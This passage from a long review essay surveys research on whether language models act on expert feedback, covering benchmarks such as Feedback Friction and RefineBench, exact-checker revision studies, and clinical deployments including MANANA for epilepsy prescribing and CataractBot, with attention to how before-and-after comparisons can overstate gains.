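For both kinds of reflection, the writer saw the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It was told to explain the mistake without revealing the final answer, and software replaced any remaining mention of the answer with a placeholder. Otherwise the solver could have simply copied the answer.

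The five solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking (long reasoning before the answer). The nine tasks were two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three of multiple-choice academic questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, which covers difficult science), and two kinds of multiplication.

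With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with comments, 10.6 points more than without them.

The team compared each solver's accuracy with its target accuracy, the accuracy an ideal model would reach by making full use of all the feedback the solver received. Suppose a solver has answered 70 of 100 questions correctly after ten rounds. The feedback was clear and accurate on 24 of the other 30, and on the last six, either the feedback was misleading or the question was flawed. An ideal model would have solved the 24 as well, so the target accuracy is 94%, and the solver is 24 points short. The six do not count against the solver because it received no usable feedback on them.

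The solvers improved quickly in the first two to four rounds, then consistently levelled off below their targets. After ten rounds, even the best were still 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about four to eight problems, but the pattern was similar on larger tasks.

The largest failure was in a multiplication task that used base 16, where 5 × 5 is 19 because "19" stands for one sixteen and nine ones. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at multiplying ordinary five-digit numbers, but no solver exceeded 20% in base 16, even though the software hid only the last step of the worked solution and showed the intermediate products. GPT-4.1 mini also made mistakes in base 16, which lowered the target accuracy, but the solvers fell short of that target too. They did not carry out the method they were shown, perhaps because it conflicted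 with the arithmetic they had learned in training.

### Why the solvers got stuck

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the questions that remained unsolved by cause. Two people checked 50 errors from each task, and their labels matched o4-mini's 96% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest solver, the causes were:

| Task | Model did not act on accurate feedback | Feedback was wrong or unclear | Other |
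|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

The first column probably overstates the model's resistance to correct feedback, because feedback can be accurate and still leave out what the solver needs. In one of the team's examples, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback advised it to review the historical timeline and find the cereal whose yields had improved first, and it chose wheat again. If a model's training points to wheat as that cereal, it cannot work out the right crop from this advice. The feedback writer could not name the crop because that would have given away the answer, whereas an expert can supply a missing fact.

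Missing knowledge cannot explain all of these failures. On a question with four options, a solver that ruled out each option it was told was wrong would reach the right one by its third retry at the latest, even with no knowledge of the subject. But solvers often returned to the same one or two options. This is the study's clearest evidence of feedback friction, because the feedback they did not use was enough to find the answer.

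The researchers ruled out several possible causes of friction. It was not consistently linked to how familiar a topic was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Longer calculations did not make it worse, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication. The three Llama models mostly got stuck on different questions. Among the questions that at least one of them never solved, the share that none of the three solved ranged from 0.7% in five-digit multiplication to 35.7% on AIME. Presenting the feedback as a conversation rather than a single prompt made little difference.

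Confidence did predict friction. The team measured it by semantic entropy, which shows how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those that gave the same final answer, and computed

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If the probability divides evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At low entropy, feedback corrected almost none of the remaining errors. At higher entropy, it corrected 40–80% of them.

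The link between low entropy and resistance to feedback explains less than it seems to, because Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled the answers after the model had read the feedback. A model that repeats its wrong answer 50 times at that point is already resisting, so low entropy is partly a measure of the resistance it is supposed to predict. A different measure of confidence, based on the token probabilities in the solver's first answer, predicted later improvement poorly. The researchers say that the underlying mechanism is unknown.

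A model's assurance that it has understood feedback does not indicate whether it will act on it. When the researchers asked solvers whether they understood the feedback and would update their view of the problem, the solvers said yes more than 95% of the time, then often repeated the mistake. If the dosing model replies that it understands and will check kidney function in future, the paediatrician still can't tell whether it will do so in its next answer.

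Forcing two of the Llama models to vary their answers raised accuracy somewhat, but it stayed below the targets. In each round, the team had the models produce 25 answers, discarded any final answer that had already proved wrong, and chose at random from the rest. Making the answers more random without discarding earlier wrong ones gave little benefit.

### When the feedback names what is missing

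A benchmark published later in 2025 seems to contradict these results. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam. Each problem had a checklist averaging 9.9 yes/no questions about what a good answer must contain. Some checklists came from the institutions that had set the problems. For the rest, language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. Six specialists with doctorates then reviewed 854 of the items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

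GPT-4.1 marked every answer against its checklist. In the guided condition, the failed items became the feedback for the next turn. In the unguided condition, the model tried to improve its answer without being told what was wrong. An answer passed only if it met every item, so if a model met each of ten items 85% of the time, independently, only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of its answers would pass.

| Model | Passed at first | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
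|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4% | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5% | 4.7% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points, and many got worse. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% after a single revision with feedback. The smallest models improved much less when given feedback, so they had trouble acting on it as well as finding their own faults.

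When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist, without marking the items it had failed, 75.8% of its answers passed by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% without guidance and 94.7% when it saw only the items it had failed. The model could make most of the corrections once it knew the criteria. Its main difficulty without guidance was finding out what a good answer required.

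In the partly guided condition, models could receive feedback on only half of each checklist. They dealt with the items they were told about and made much less progress on the others. A paediatrician who objects only to the missing kidney check should therefore expect a revision that mentions kidneys but still overlooks the allergy, because her comment doesn't reliably prompt the model to look for similar omissions.

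*RefineBench* and *Feedback Friction* can both be right because they tested different kinds of help. A checklist item in *RefineBench* states what the answer must contain. Most items came from a reference answer, so an item may even include the fact the model lacked, and the model can pass by adding it. The feedback in *Feedback Friction* identified the wrong step but deliberately hid the answer, which the solver still had to find. The choice of models does not explain the difference, since both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used nearly all the guidance in *RefineBench* but levelled off well short of its target on AIME in *Feedback Friction*.

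In *RefineBench*, GPT-4.1 both identified the failed checklist items and judged whether the revision had fixed them. A score of 98.4% therefore means that, in GPT-4.1's judgment, the model satisfied nearly every criterion on the list. The answer could still have faults that the list didn't cover.

In practice, an expert does better to say what a correct answer needs than only to say that something is wrong. A model can act directly on "Ask for kidney function before you state a dose", but "Your reasoning about clearance is wrong, so look at it again" leaves it to find the right reasoning itself, as the solvers had to do on AIME.

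### Eight revisions with an exact checker

In both studies, a model wrote or judged the feedback, so some of it was wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed this uncertainty by having a program check rules that leave no room for opinion. They tested 19 models on three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each:

- **Exact length:** write a text with a given number of words that includes certain words or phrases.
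- **Lexical rules:** use specified words, in some cases at particular positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional rules:** write a given number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. It might report, for example, that a draft had 131 words, that the target was 120, that the model should delete 11, and that one required word was missing. The model could revise up to eight times, and the same program decided whether it had succeeded. These are some of the results:

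| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after revisions | Lexical, after revisions | Compositional, after revisions | Mean after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
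| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two best models seldom hit the word count on their first attempt but almost always did after feedback, so their success on this task came from acting on the reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 96% after four revisions.

The other models often failed despite reading equally exact reports, and worse first drafts don't fully explain why. In a further comparison, the researchers gave pairs of models the same first draft in 240 exact-length cases. Starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% and Qwen in 17.1%. Llama was also 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points ahead in every other comparison of this kind, so the ability to act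 on feedback is partly separate from the ability to write a good first draft.

Some models responded to requests in distinctive ways. When the program asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, its typical revision left the word count unchanged. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. An expert who uses one model regularly could learn to allow for such habits, but a correction that works with one model may need different wording with another.

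### Repeated answers

In most failed sequences (78.7% to 90.2%, depending on the task), the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. On the exact-length task, sequences that contained repeats by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the current draft was from its target.

Deleting the earlier drafts and comments from the context stopped models from repeating themselves more often than it led them to solve the problem. The researchers took exact-length cases in which a model was repeating itself, kept only the task, the latest draft and the latest report, and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B produced a new draft at the next step 42.2 percentage points more often than with the full history, and GLM-4 9B 49.2 points more often. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points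 to 8.3% for GLM. With some other models and tasks, removing the history made repetition more likely.

More rounds didn't help much either. Of 144 failed cases that the team continued to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded and 19 ran out of context. If the dosing model gives the paediatrician the same answer twice, she will probably gain little by repeating her comment. A new session that starts with the correction is worth one try. If that fails, a different model or an outside check is likely to be a better use of her time.

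### What the newer models have changed

These results show that size is now a poor guide to whether a model will act on feedback. The earlier conclusion that only the largest models can follow a simple comment no longer holds. In 2022, following one took a model with 175 billion weights, which still succeeded less than 40% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion weights, now does far better on tasks that are at least as demanding, and its mean score of 75.8% is slightly higher than the 72.6% of the 70-billion-weight Llama model.

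The newer results also show that feedback friction is not a fixed property of language models, since the strongest models of 2026 have almost none on rules that a program can check. The results don't establish whether those models would still fail to make full use of feedback on problems like those in AIME or GPQA when it leaves out the answer. A report that a draft is 11 words too long contains everything needed to correct it, while a comment on a faulty proof may not. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps it found apply to that generation. Neither Jiang, Liu and colleagues nor the *RefineBench* team repeated its experiment with newer models.

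The exact-feedback study also does not cover incomplete comments or aims that are a matter of judgement, as its researchers point out. Much professional advice involves both. A therapist who tells a model to sound less hurried gives it no numerical target, and no program can measure how far it still has to go.

### Would the model have fixed the mistake anyway?

A model that revises an answer well after feedback might have found the error on a second look even without the feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, therefore compared revisions made with and without feedback. They started from answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer in four different ways. One way was to leave out a crucial detail. In their example, a database command that should delete only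 inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. The missing kidney check is the same type of mistake, since the answer still reads well without it.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the simulated user comments. For a second test, the researchers extracted 1,000 pieces of feedback that real people had given in conversations with chatbots. They kept those that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the revisions fixed the problem.

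| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The stronger model fixed most of the problems by itself, so feedback could add less, whereas in *RefineBench* unguided revision achieved almost nothing. The planted errors were single faults in otherwise good answers, which are probably easier to find than the several shortcomings of a model's own answer to a hard question. The figures for real conversations are less certain, because agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24) when a person checked some of the judge's decisions. For planted errors, agreement was high (0.81).

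On a smaller set of planted errors, the researchers varied how much the comment revealed. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the errors without feedback, 59.5% with a comment that only flagged an error, 65.9% with one that identified the problem and 80.8% with one that explained the solution. Gemini 3 Flash improved in the same order, from 86.3% to 89.7%, 92.8% and 95.6%. An expert who only has time to flag an answer as wrong still helps, but explaining how to fix it helps about three times as much.

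The most worrying result is that a model judging revisions often failed to prefer the corrected one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases in which the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the one made without it did not, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and only 34% of those from real conversations. In the rest, it chose the faulty revision or called a tie. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the researchers think the judge favoured those changes. The judge also did worse on errors that a model of similar ability had been unable to fix alone.

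This matters for prompt optimisers that keep or reject edits by automatic score. If a model does the scoring, it may reject a change that fixed what the expert complained about, because it cannot detect the mistake she saw. It is safer to give the judge her comment and have it check whether the new answer resolves her complaint. The researchers used a test of this kind to find which problems the revisions had fixed.

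### Short comments and long ones

An expert also has to decide how much to write. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feedback as an Interface*, using seven open models of 7 to 27 billion weights that translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records. A model scored each translation and commented on it. Another model rewrote 29,400 of these comments in different forms and was told to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation the same. The compact version gave little more than those three things and was about 45% as long as the original comment. The detailed version kept the explanations and qualifications.

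On xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, translations revised once with compact comments averaged 83.30, and those revised once with detailed comments averaged 80.67. Compact comments did better for every model in every language pair. But the unrevised translations had averaged 83.46 over the full set, so the advantage of compact comments was mostly that they lowered scores less. Asking the models to translate a second time without any comment raised the score by 0.39 points on a smaller sample.

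The reason for the difference is uncertain. Length alone does not seem to explain it, since longer comments within each group did not go with lower scores. The detail may have led the model to change parts of the translation that were already good. The detail may also have been wrong, because the comments came from fairly small models that had no reference translation to compare with. A compact version could then help simply by leaving out bad advice, and the result would be weak evidence about detailed comments from a professional translator.

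Other changes in wording mattered less. The researchers asked the commenting models directly for either structured comments, with labelled parts, or neutrally worded ones. The mean scores were 76.88 and 76.30 respectively, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. The evidence on tone is even weaker. The researchers checked 12 comments that a model had rewritten in a negative tone, and only seven fully preserved the original criticism, so any effect of harsher wording could come from a change in what the comment said. These results give experts no good reason to spend time on polite or stern phrasing.

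The study suggests separating the instruction from the explanation. The paediatrician's comment to the model could be as short as "Do not state a dose yet. Ask for the child's kidney function first." The rule's writer still needs her explanation, but it can stay in the record of the rule, outside the model's context, unless a test shows that the model does better with it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's stored rules did no better with reasons attached either.

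## How much has expert feedback improved accuracy in professional work?

In medicine, researchers have tested written corrections on real patients' records and in a working hospital service, and some of the gains were large. But most studies in which experts commented on answers had no control group, and the studies with the best controls mostly used recorded decisions or answer keys as feedback.

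### MANANA: learning from prescriptions

Epilepsy specialists are scarce in poorer countries, and general-purpose models tend to prescribe as Western doctors do. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frozen model could learn local practice from a small number of Ugandan children's records. The system, MANANA, reads the notes from a clinic visit and proposes three regimens, each a set of drugs chosen from ten. Its answer counts as correct if one of the three regimens contains exactly the drugs the doctor prescribed, regardless of dose.

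The records came from two referral centres, with 332 patients in Cohort A and 367 in Cohort B. MANANA learned from 50 Cohort A patients, and the researchers used another 20 to compare versions of the prompt. The held-out test used other Cohort A patients and all of Cohort B, which had different clinicians, note formats and prescribing habits.

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, plays three roles:

1. The predictor reads the notes, any earlier prescriptions and the rules learned so far, then proposes three regimens.
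2. The inspector sees what the doctor prescribed, diagnoses any mismatch and writes one candidate lesson.
3. After every ten visits, the architect reviews all the lessons so far. It may add one rule, but only if lessons from at least two separate visits support it.

One learned rule was to add levetiracetam before changing carbamazepine when a child tolerates carbamazepine but it only partly controls focal seizures (those that start in one part of the brain). Another was not to increase treatment after a single seizure triggered by fever. A second version of MANANA replaces the list of rules with a few specialist prompts, each extracting one kind of information from the notes for the predictor.

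Requiring support from two visits prevents a rule from being based on one unusual patient. When the researchers dropped this requirement from the rule-list version, its accuracy on first visits in Cohort B fell from 72.1% to 61.2%.

The comparison included TextGrad, GEPA (run through the DSPy programming framework) and ExpeL, which collects lessons from a model's past attempts. The first four columns are for first visits, and the last two are for later visits where the doctor changed the drugs.

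| Share of visits correct (%) | One drug, A | Several drugs, A | One drug, B | Several drugs, B | Changed drugs, A | Changed drugs, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 44.4 | 10.1 | 53.1 | 24.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Prompt refined with clinicians | 78.4 | 14.5 | 76.7 | 39.4 | 33.9 | 46.4 |
| ExpeL | 67.2 | 18.9 | 83.1 | 32.0 | 25.8 | 51.6 |
| TextGrad | 87.4 | 21.9 | 74.0 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 41.7 |
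| DSPy with GEPA | 87.1 | 24.5 | 81.8 | 44.8 | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| MANANA, rule list | 87.0 | 25.3 | 82.2 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 47.3 |
| MANANA, specialist prompts | 89.7 | 30.8 | 87.3 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 55.6 |

Over all visits, the specialist version scored 38.8 points higher than the starting prompt in Cohort A and 33.7 points higher in Cohort B. Its lead over GEPA, the strongest rival overall, was only 3.3 points in Cohort A (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.0) and 2.1 in Cohort B (−0.3 to 4.2). Learning from local cases therefore mattered far more than the choice of method. The starting prompt is a weak baseline, however. Compared with the prompt the researchers had refined with clinicians, the specialist version gained between 7.5 and 14 points, depending on the cohort and visit.

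Repeat prescriptions also account for much of the overall scores. Doctors kept the same drugs at 85.1% of second and third visits in Cohort A and 76.6% in Cohort B, so a program that copied the previous prescription would have been right that often with a single guess. When the doctor did change the drugs, the specialist version included the new regimen among its three guesses only 39.0% of the time in Cohort A and 55.6% in Cohort B.

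### Averaging over successive prompts

Each round of learning produces a slightly different prompt. Most optimisers use only one of them at the end, but MANANA can combine several, a method that Rajesh and colleagues call Bayesian prompt averaging. They keep the five prompts that did best on the 20 validation patients and compute a probability for each regimen y, given a patient's history x:

p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ πⱼ · 1[the j-th proposal under prompt k is y]

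The weight wₖ is larger for prompts that did better in validation. The values πⱼ are 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 for a prompt's first, second and third proposals. The last term is 1 if the proposal is y and 0 otherwise. Suppose the five prompts have equal weight, and four propose carbamazepine first while the fifth proposes it second. Carbamazepine then gets 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11 ≈ 0.70.

With this method, the system's top proposal matched the prescription at 70% of visits in Cohort A, up from 66%, and at 75% in Cohort B, up from 73%. The lower figures come from a simple majority vote among the prompts that MANANA had already learned, not from a system without feedback, so the gains measure only the effect of weighting the votes. The share of visits with a match among the top three proposals did not change.

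The probabilities are more useful for deciding which cases a specialist should see:

| Cases the system handles itself | Top proposal correct, Cohort A | Top proposal correct, Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| The most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| The most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

In the half of cases where the system was less confident, its top proposal was therefore right only about 50% of the time in Cohort A and 55% in Cohort B, so sending those cases to a specialist would catch most of the errors. The easy cases may largely be children who stayed on the same drugs. Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the test data to illustrate the trade-off, but a clinic would have to set its own in advance and keep checking them.

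### What the neurologists' comments added

MANANA learned from prescriptions alone, without expert explanations. Neurologists in the same project commented on answers, but the researchers used those comments to diagnose the errors of the prompt refined with clinicians. Two neurologists reviewed its reasoning on 20 Cohort A patients, 13 of whom the researchers had picked because its proposals did not match the prescriptions. They accepted the model's answer in 104 of 120 judgements, so an answer can differ from the prescription and still be reasonable.

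The experts commented that the model repeatedly treated a child's discontinued drugs as current, overlooked doses that a child had outgrown, and blamed the medicine for seizures that an infection had triggered. One neurologist pointed out that doctors often prescribe valproate rather than levetiracetam because the national formulary provides it.

The researchers built a comparison system, Consilium, with a specialist prompt for each recurring fault. At first visits, it raised accuracy from 66.0% to 79.5% in Cohort A and from 65.9% to 71.5% in Cohort B. MANANA's specialist version reached 77.1% and 73.4% before averaging, so the experts' comments and the lessons from prescriptions worked about equally well. When the researchers put all of Consilium's specialist roles into one prompt, first-visit accuracy in Cohort B fell to 64.3%, which shows that dividing the work between prompts accounted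 for part of the gain.

Matching a doctor's prescription does not necessarily benefit the patient. A doctor may prescribe a second choice because the pharmacy has run out of the first, and a model that learns from the prescription will learn to prescribe the second choice too. The specialist version matched 86.0% of prescriptions at visits where a child's seizures had decreased or stopped. But these were 92% of the visits with a record of seizure frequency, and the improvement came before the prescription the model had to predict, so that prescription could not have caused it.

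### Fewer omissions in newborns' discharge summaries

In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote discharge summaries for 401 admissions to a neonatal intensive care unit in India. Clinicians listed 72 items that a summary might need, and GPT-4o mini scored the summaries against the list and the patients' records. The team used the omissions found in this scoring to revise the prompts over 15 rounds.

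| Measure | Round 1 | Round 15 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions per patient | 2.484 | 1.807 | 0.028 |
| Unsupported statements per patient | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.317 |
| Contradictions per patient | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.884 |
| Completeness (0 to 1) | 0.913 | 0.933 | 0.262 |
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.124 |

The team tested eight measures, and only the drop in omissions was statistically significant. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A real drop is still plausible, since the revisions targeted omissions. But the team used the same patients throughout, so the study doesn't show that the final prompts would work as well on new patients.

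The structure of the system seems to have mattered more than the revisions. In a separate comparison, the model omitted 5.12 items per patient with a generic prompt, but 3.00 when it wrote each section separately with instructions specific to that section. In the main evaluation, medicines and test results accounted for 741 of the 1,010 remaining omissions. The records of test results averaged about 220,000 characters, but the software gave the model only the last 8,000, so revising the instructions could not make it report results that had been cut off.

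### CataractBot: doctors add missing facts

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery over WhatsApp, using a knowledge base written by an Indian eye hospital. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of use, during which 318 patients and people accompanying them sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors checked the medical answers, and two coordinators checked the practical ones. They marked each answer as "accurate and complete" or not, and wrote 301 corrections in their own words. A senior surgeon decided which corrected answers to add to the knowledge base.

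The experts approved 65.60% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. About three-quarters of their corrections added information, often because the bot had replied that it didn't know. The feedback came from experts doing their normal work, which makes this study closer to the paediatrician's situation than MANANA is. However, the study had no control group, and the experts who judged the answers had also supplied the corrections.

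The bot still had trouble answering questions about individual patients, such as which lens a surgeon would use, because it had no access to their records. Experts often ignored these questions because the answers would not help anyone else and so could not go into the knowledge base. Some corrections also reflected one doctor's preference rather than a mistake by the bot.

### Separating new facts from new instructions

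CataractBot's corrections mainly gave it new facts, whereas MANANA's rules changed how a model used the facts in a patient's notes. To measure how much new facts alone improve accuracy, researchers have to keep the instructions the same.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer. Each model answered under identical instructions, with and without relevant passages from the guideline. An automated judge that was not told which answers had used the passages found invented or false content in 42% of answers without them and 4% with them. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, mostly because the three weaker models improved.

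Three surgeons also rated the answers, but 98.5% of the time they could tell which ones had used the guideline, so their ratings were not really blind. The passages came from the same guideline as the correct answers, not from feedback on the models' answers. The experiment therefore shows how much the right text can help once someone has supplied it.

Changing instructions in response to errors helped less in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026). Small models wrote their own prompts for finding 19 kinds of information in dental notes. Dentists labelled 200 notes for developing the prompts and another 1,000 for the final test. Describing each kind of information and giving examples improved the results, while showing the models their own errors added only a modest benefit.

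A correction can also define how to classify facts that are already available. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 159 records of cancer trials. The researchers supplied the correct values for 299 questions, and the system turned these into small reusable programs. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 score rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Its accuracy also rose from 84.1% to 90.5% on trials whose values it had never seen, so it had learned more than individual answers. The corrections came from an answer key, and the researchers describe them as simulated expert feedback.

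### Which errors fell and which remained

Feedback worked best when the same thing was missing in many cases. It reduced omissions in the newborns' summaries, supplied facts that CataractBot lacked and taught MANANA local prescribing habits. In the cancer-trial study, the largest gains were in categories that depended on the table's wording. The score for classifying dosing schedules, for example, rose from 21.0% to 93.1%.

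The remaining errors mostly depended on the particular case. A stored rule can make a model request a child's kidney function result, for example, but can't supply it. Contradictions in the newborns' summaries did not decrease, and MANANA still missed many changes of treatment and combinations of drugs. Some trial questions did not specify which result they were about, and the system got all of these wrong both before and after feedback.

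Reusing a correction can also create new errors. In the same trial study, the score for one group of drugs fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a rule it had learned for a similar group.

### Why before-and-after comparisons overstate the effect

An improvement after feedback can have other causes. To isolate the effect of the feedback, researchers need to subtract the change that would have happened without it:

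effect = (after − before, with feedback) − (after − before, without feedback)

A study without a control group measures only the change in scores from before the feedback to after it, so anything else that raises scores over the same period looks like a benefit of the feedback.

The simplest problem is testing a model on answers it has already been given. Vo, Dahal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for antimicrobial classification*, had four chatbots sort 7,239 drug names into antibiotics, antifungals, antivirals and others. They showed each chatbot the correct answers for 20% of its errors, then had it sort the whole list again, including the drugs it had just seen. If a chatbot corrected all of those and nothing else, its errors would fall by exactly 20%. The last column estimates how many of its other errors each one corrected, assuming that it used every answer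 it was shown:

| Chatbot | Fall in all errors | Estimated fall in errors it had not been shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 20.0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 23.2% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.2% | 62% |

Gemini seems to have learned something more general, while Copilot's whole improvement could have come from copying the answers it was given. Even Gemini's result is uncertain, because the second prompt also told the chatbots to check their work and listed the types of drug they were likely to confuse. A control group given that prompt without the answers would have shown how much these additions helped.

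Retesting only the failures causes a similar problem. Because a model's answers vary by chance, some failures will disappear on a second attempt without any feedback.

The cases may also change between rounds. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026), three family doctors rated questions that a model had written for patients to ask about their laboratory results. Their ratings and interviews guided two revisions of the prompt, and the researchers report clearer questions and fewer irrelevant ones. But the first round used three patient profiles, the second six and the third nine, so some of the difference may come from the new profiles. The doctors who gave the feedback also judged its effect.

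In other studies, the software or its users changed. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots with simulated patients over two to four rounds. The tests exposed a dangerous fault, in which a chatbot recognised an emergency but withdrew its advice when the patient played down the symptoms. However, the teams revised the prompts, the surrounding software and the scoring criteria between rounds, so a change in score can't be attributed to the new prompts alone.

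*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* followed 27 healthcare providers who received drafted replies to patients' messages. After the prompt changed, the providers' comments on the drafts became less negative, but they used fewer drafts. Use rose from 17.5% during the study to 35.8% when nurses joined later, which shows that this measure can depend heavily on who is using the system.

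Several of these doubts apply to CataractBot's 19-point gain. Patients may have asked easier questions later, or the doctors may have become more willing to approve an adequate answer. In a fairer test, the original and updated versions would answer the same new questions, and doctors who had not written the corrections would judge the answers without knowing which version produced them.

### Law, finance and teaching

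The lawyers who used PolicyPad wrote rules that model developers had not thought of, but nobody scored the answers those rules produced. Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested a model on a financial analyst's tasks, but they wrote the corrections themselves and measured whether the model followed them.

Szymanski and colleagues worked with real teaching consultants, but they studied how the experts took part, not how much more accurate the chatbot became. Some consultants worried about giving away their knowledge and having a chatbot copy their work. These worries could also affect accuracy, since an expert who fears being replaced has less reason to explain a correction fully.

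## Does feedback change how a model reasons, or only what it writes?

Lawyers often set out an argument as issue, rule, application and conclusion. A model can adopt this structure perfectly and keep its mistake. Suppose the law gives a claimant six years from a breach of contract to sue. A client signed a contract in March 2018, the supplier broke it in June 2021, and in October 2026 the client asks whether she can still sue. The model answers in one muddled paragraph that she is too late. Her lawyer asks for a properly structured argument, and the model writes:

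- **Issue:** whether the client can still sue.
- **Rule:** a claimant has six years to sue for breach of contract.
- **Application:** the client signed in March 2018, so the six years ended in March 2024.
- **Conclusion:** she is too late.

Every part is in place, but the model has counted from the signing instead of the breach. The client has until June 2027. Feedback can change three things in a case like this, and each needs its own test:

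| What changes | In the lawyer's case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | The answer has all four parts | Read the answer |
| The steps that lead to the answer | The model counts from the breach | Change only the date of the breach and see whether the conclusion follows |
| The ability to solve new problems of this kind | The model finds the right starting date in other contract disputes | Use new cases on which nobody has commented |

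If the lawyer now explains that the time limit runs from the breach, the model will probably answer that the client can sue. But it may have reversed its answer only because she rejected it. To find out, she can change the date of the breach to June 2019 and leave the signing date as it is. A model that counts from the breach will answer that the time limit expired in June 2025.

### Comments on particular steps

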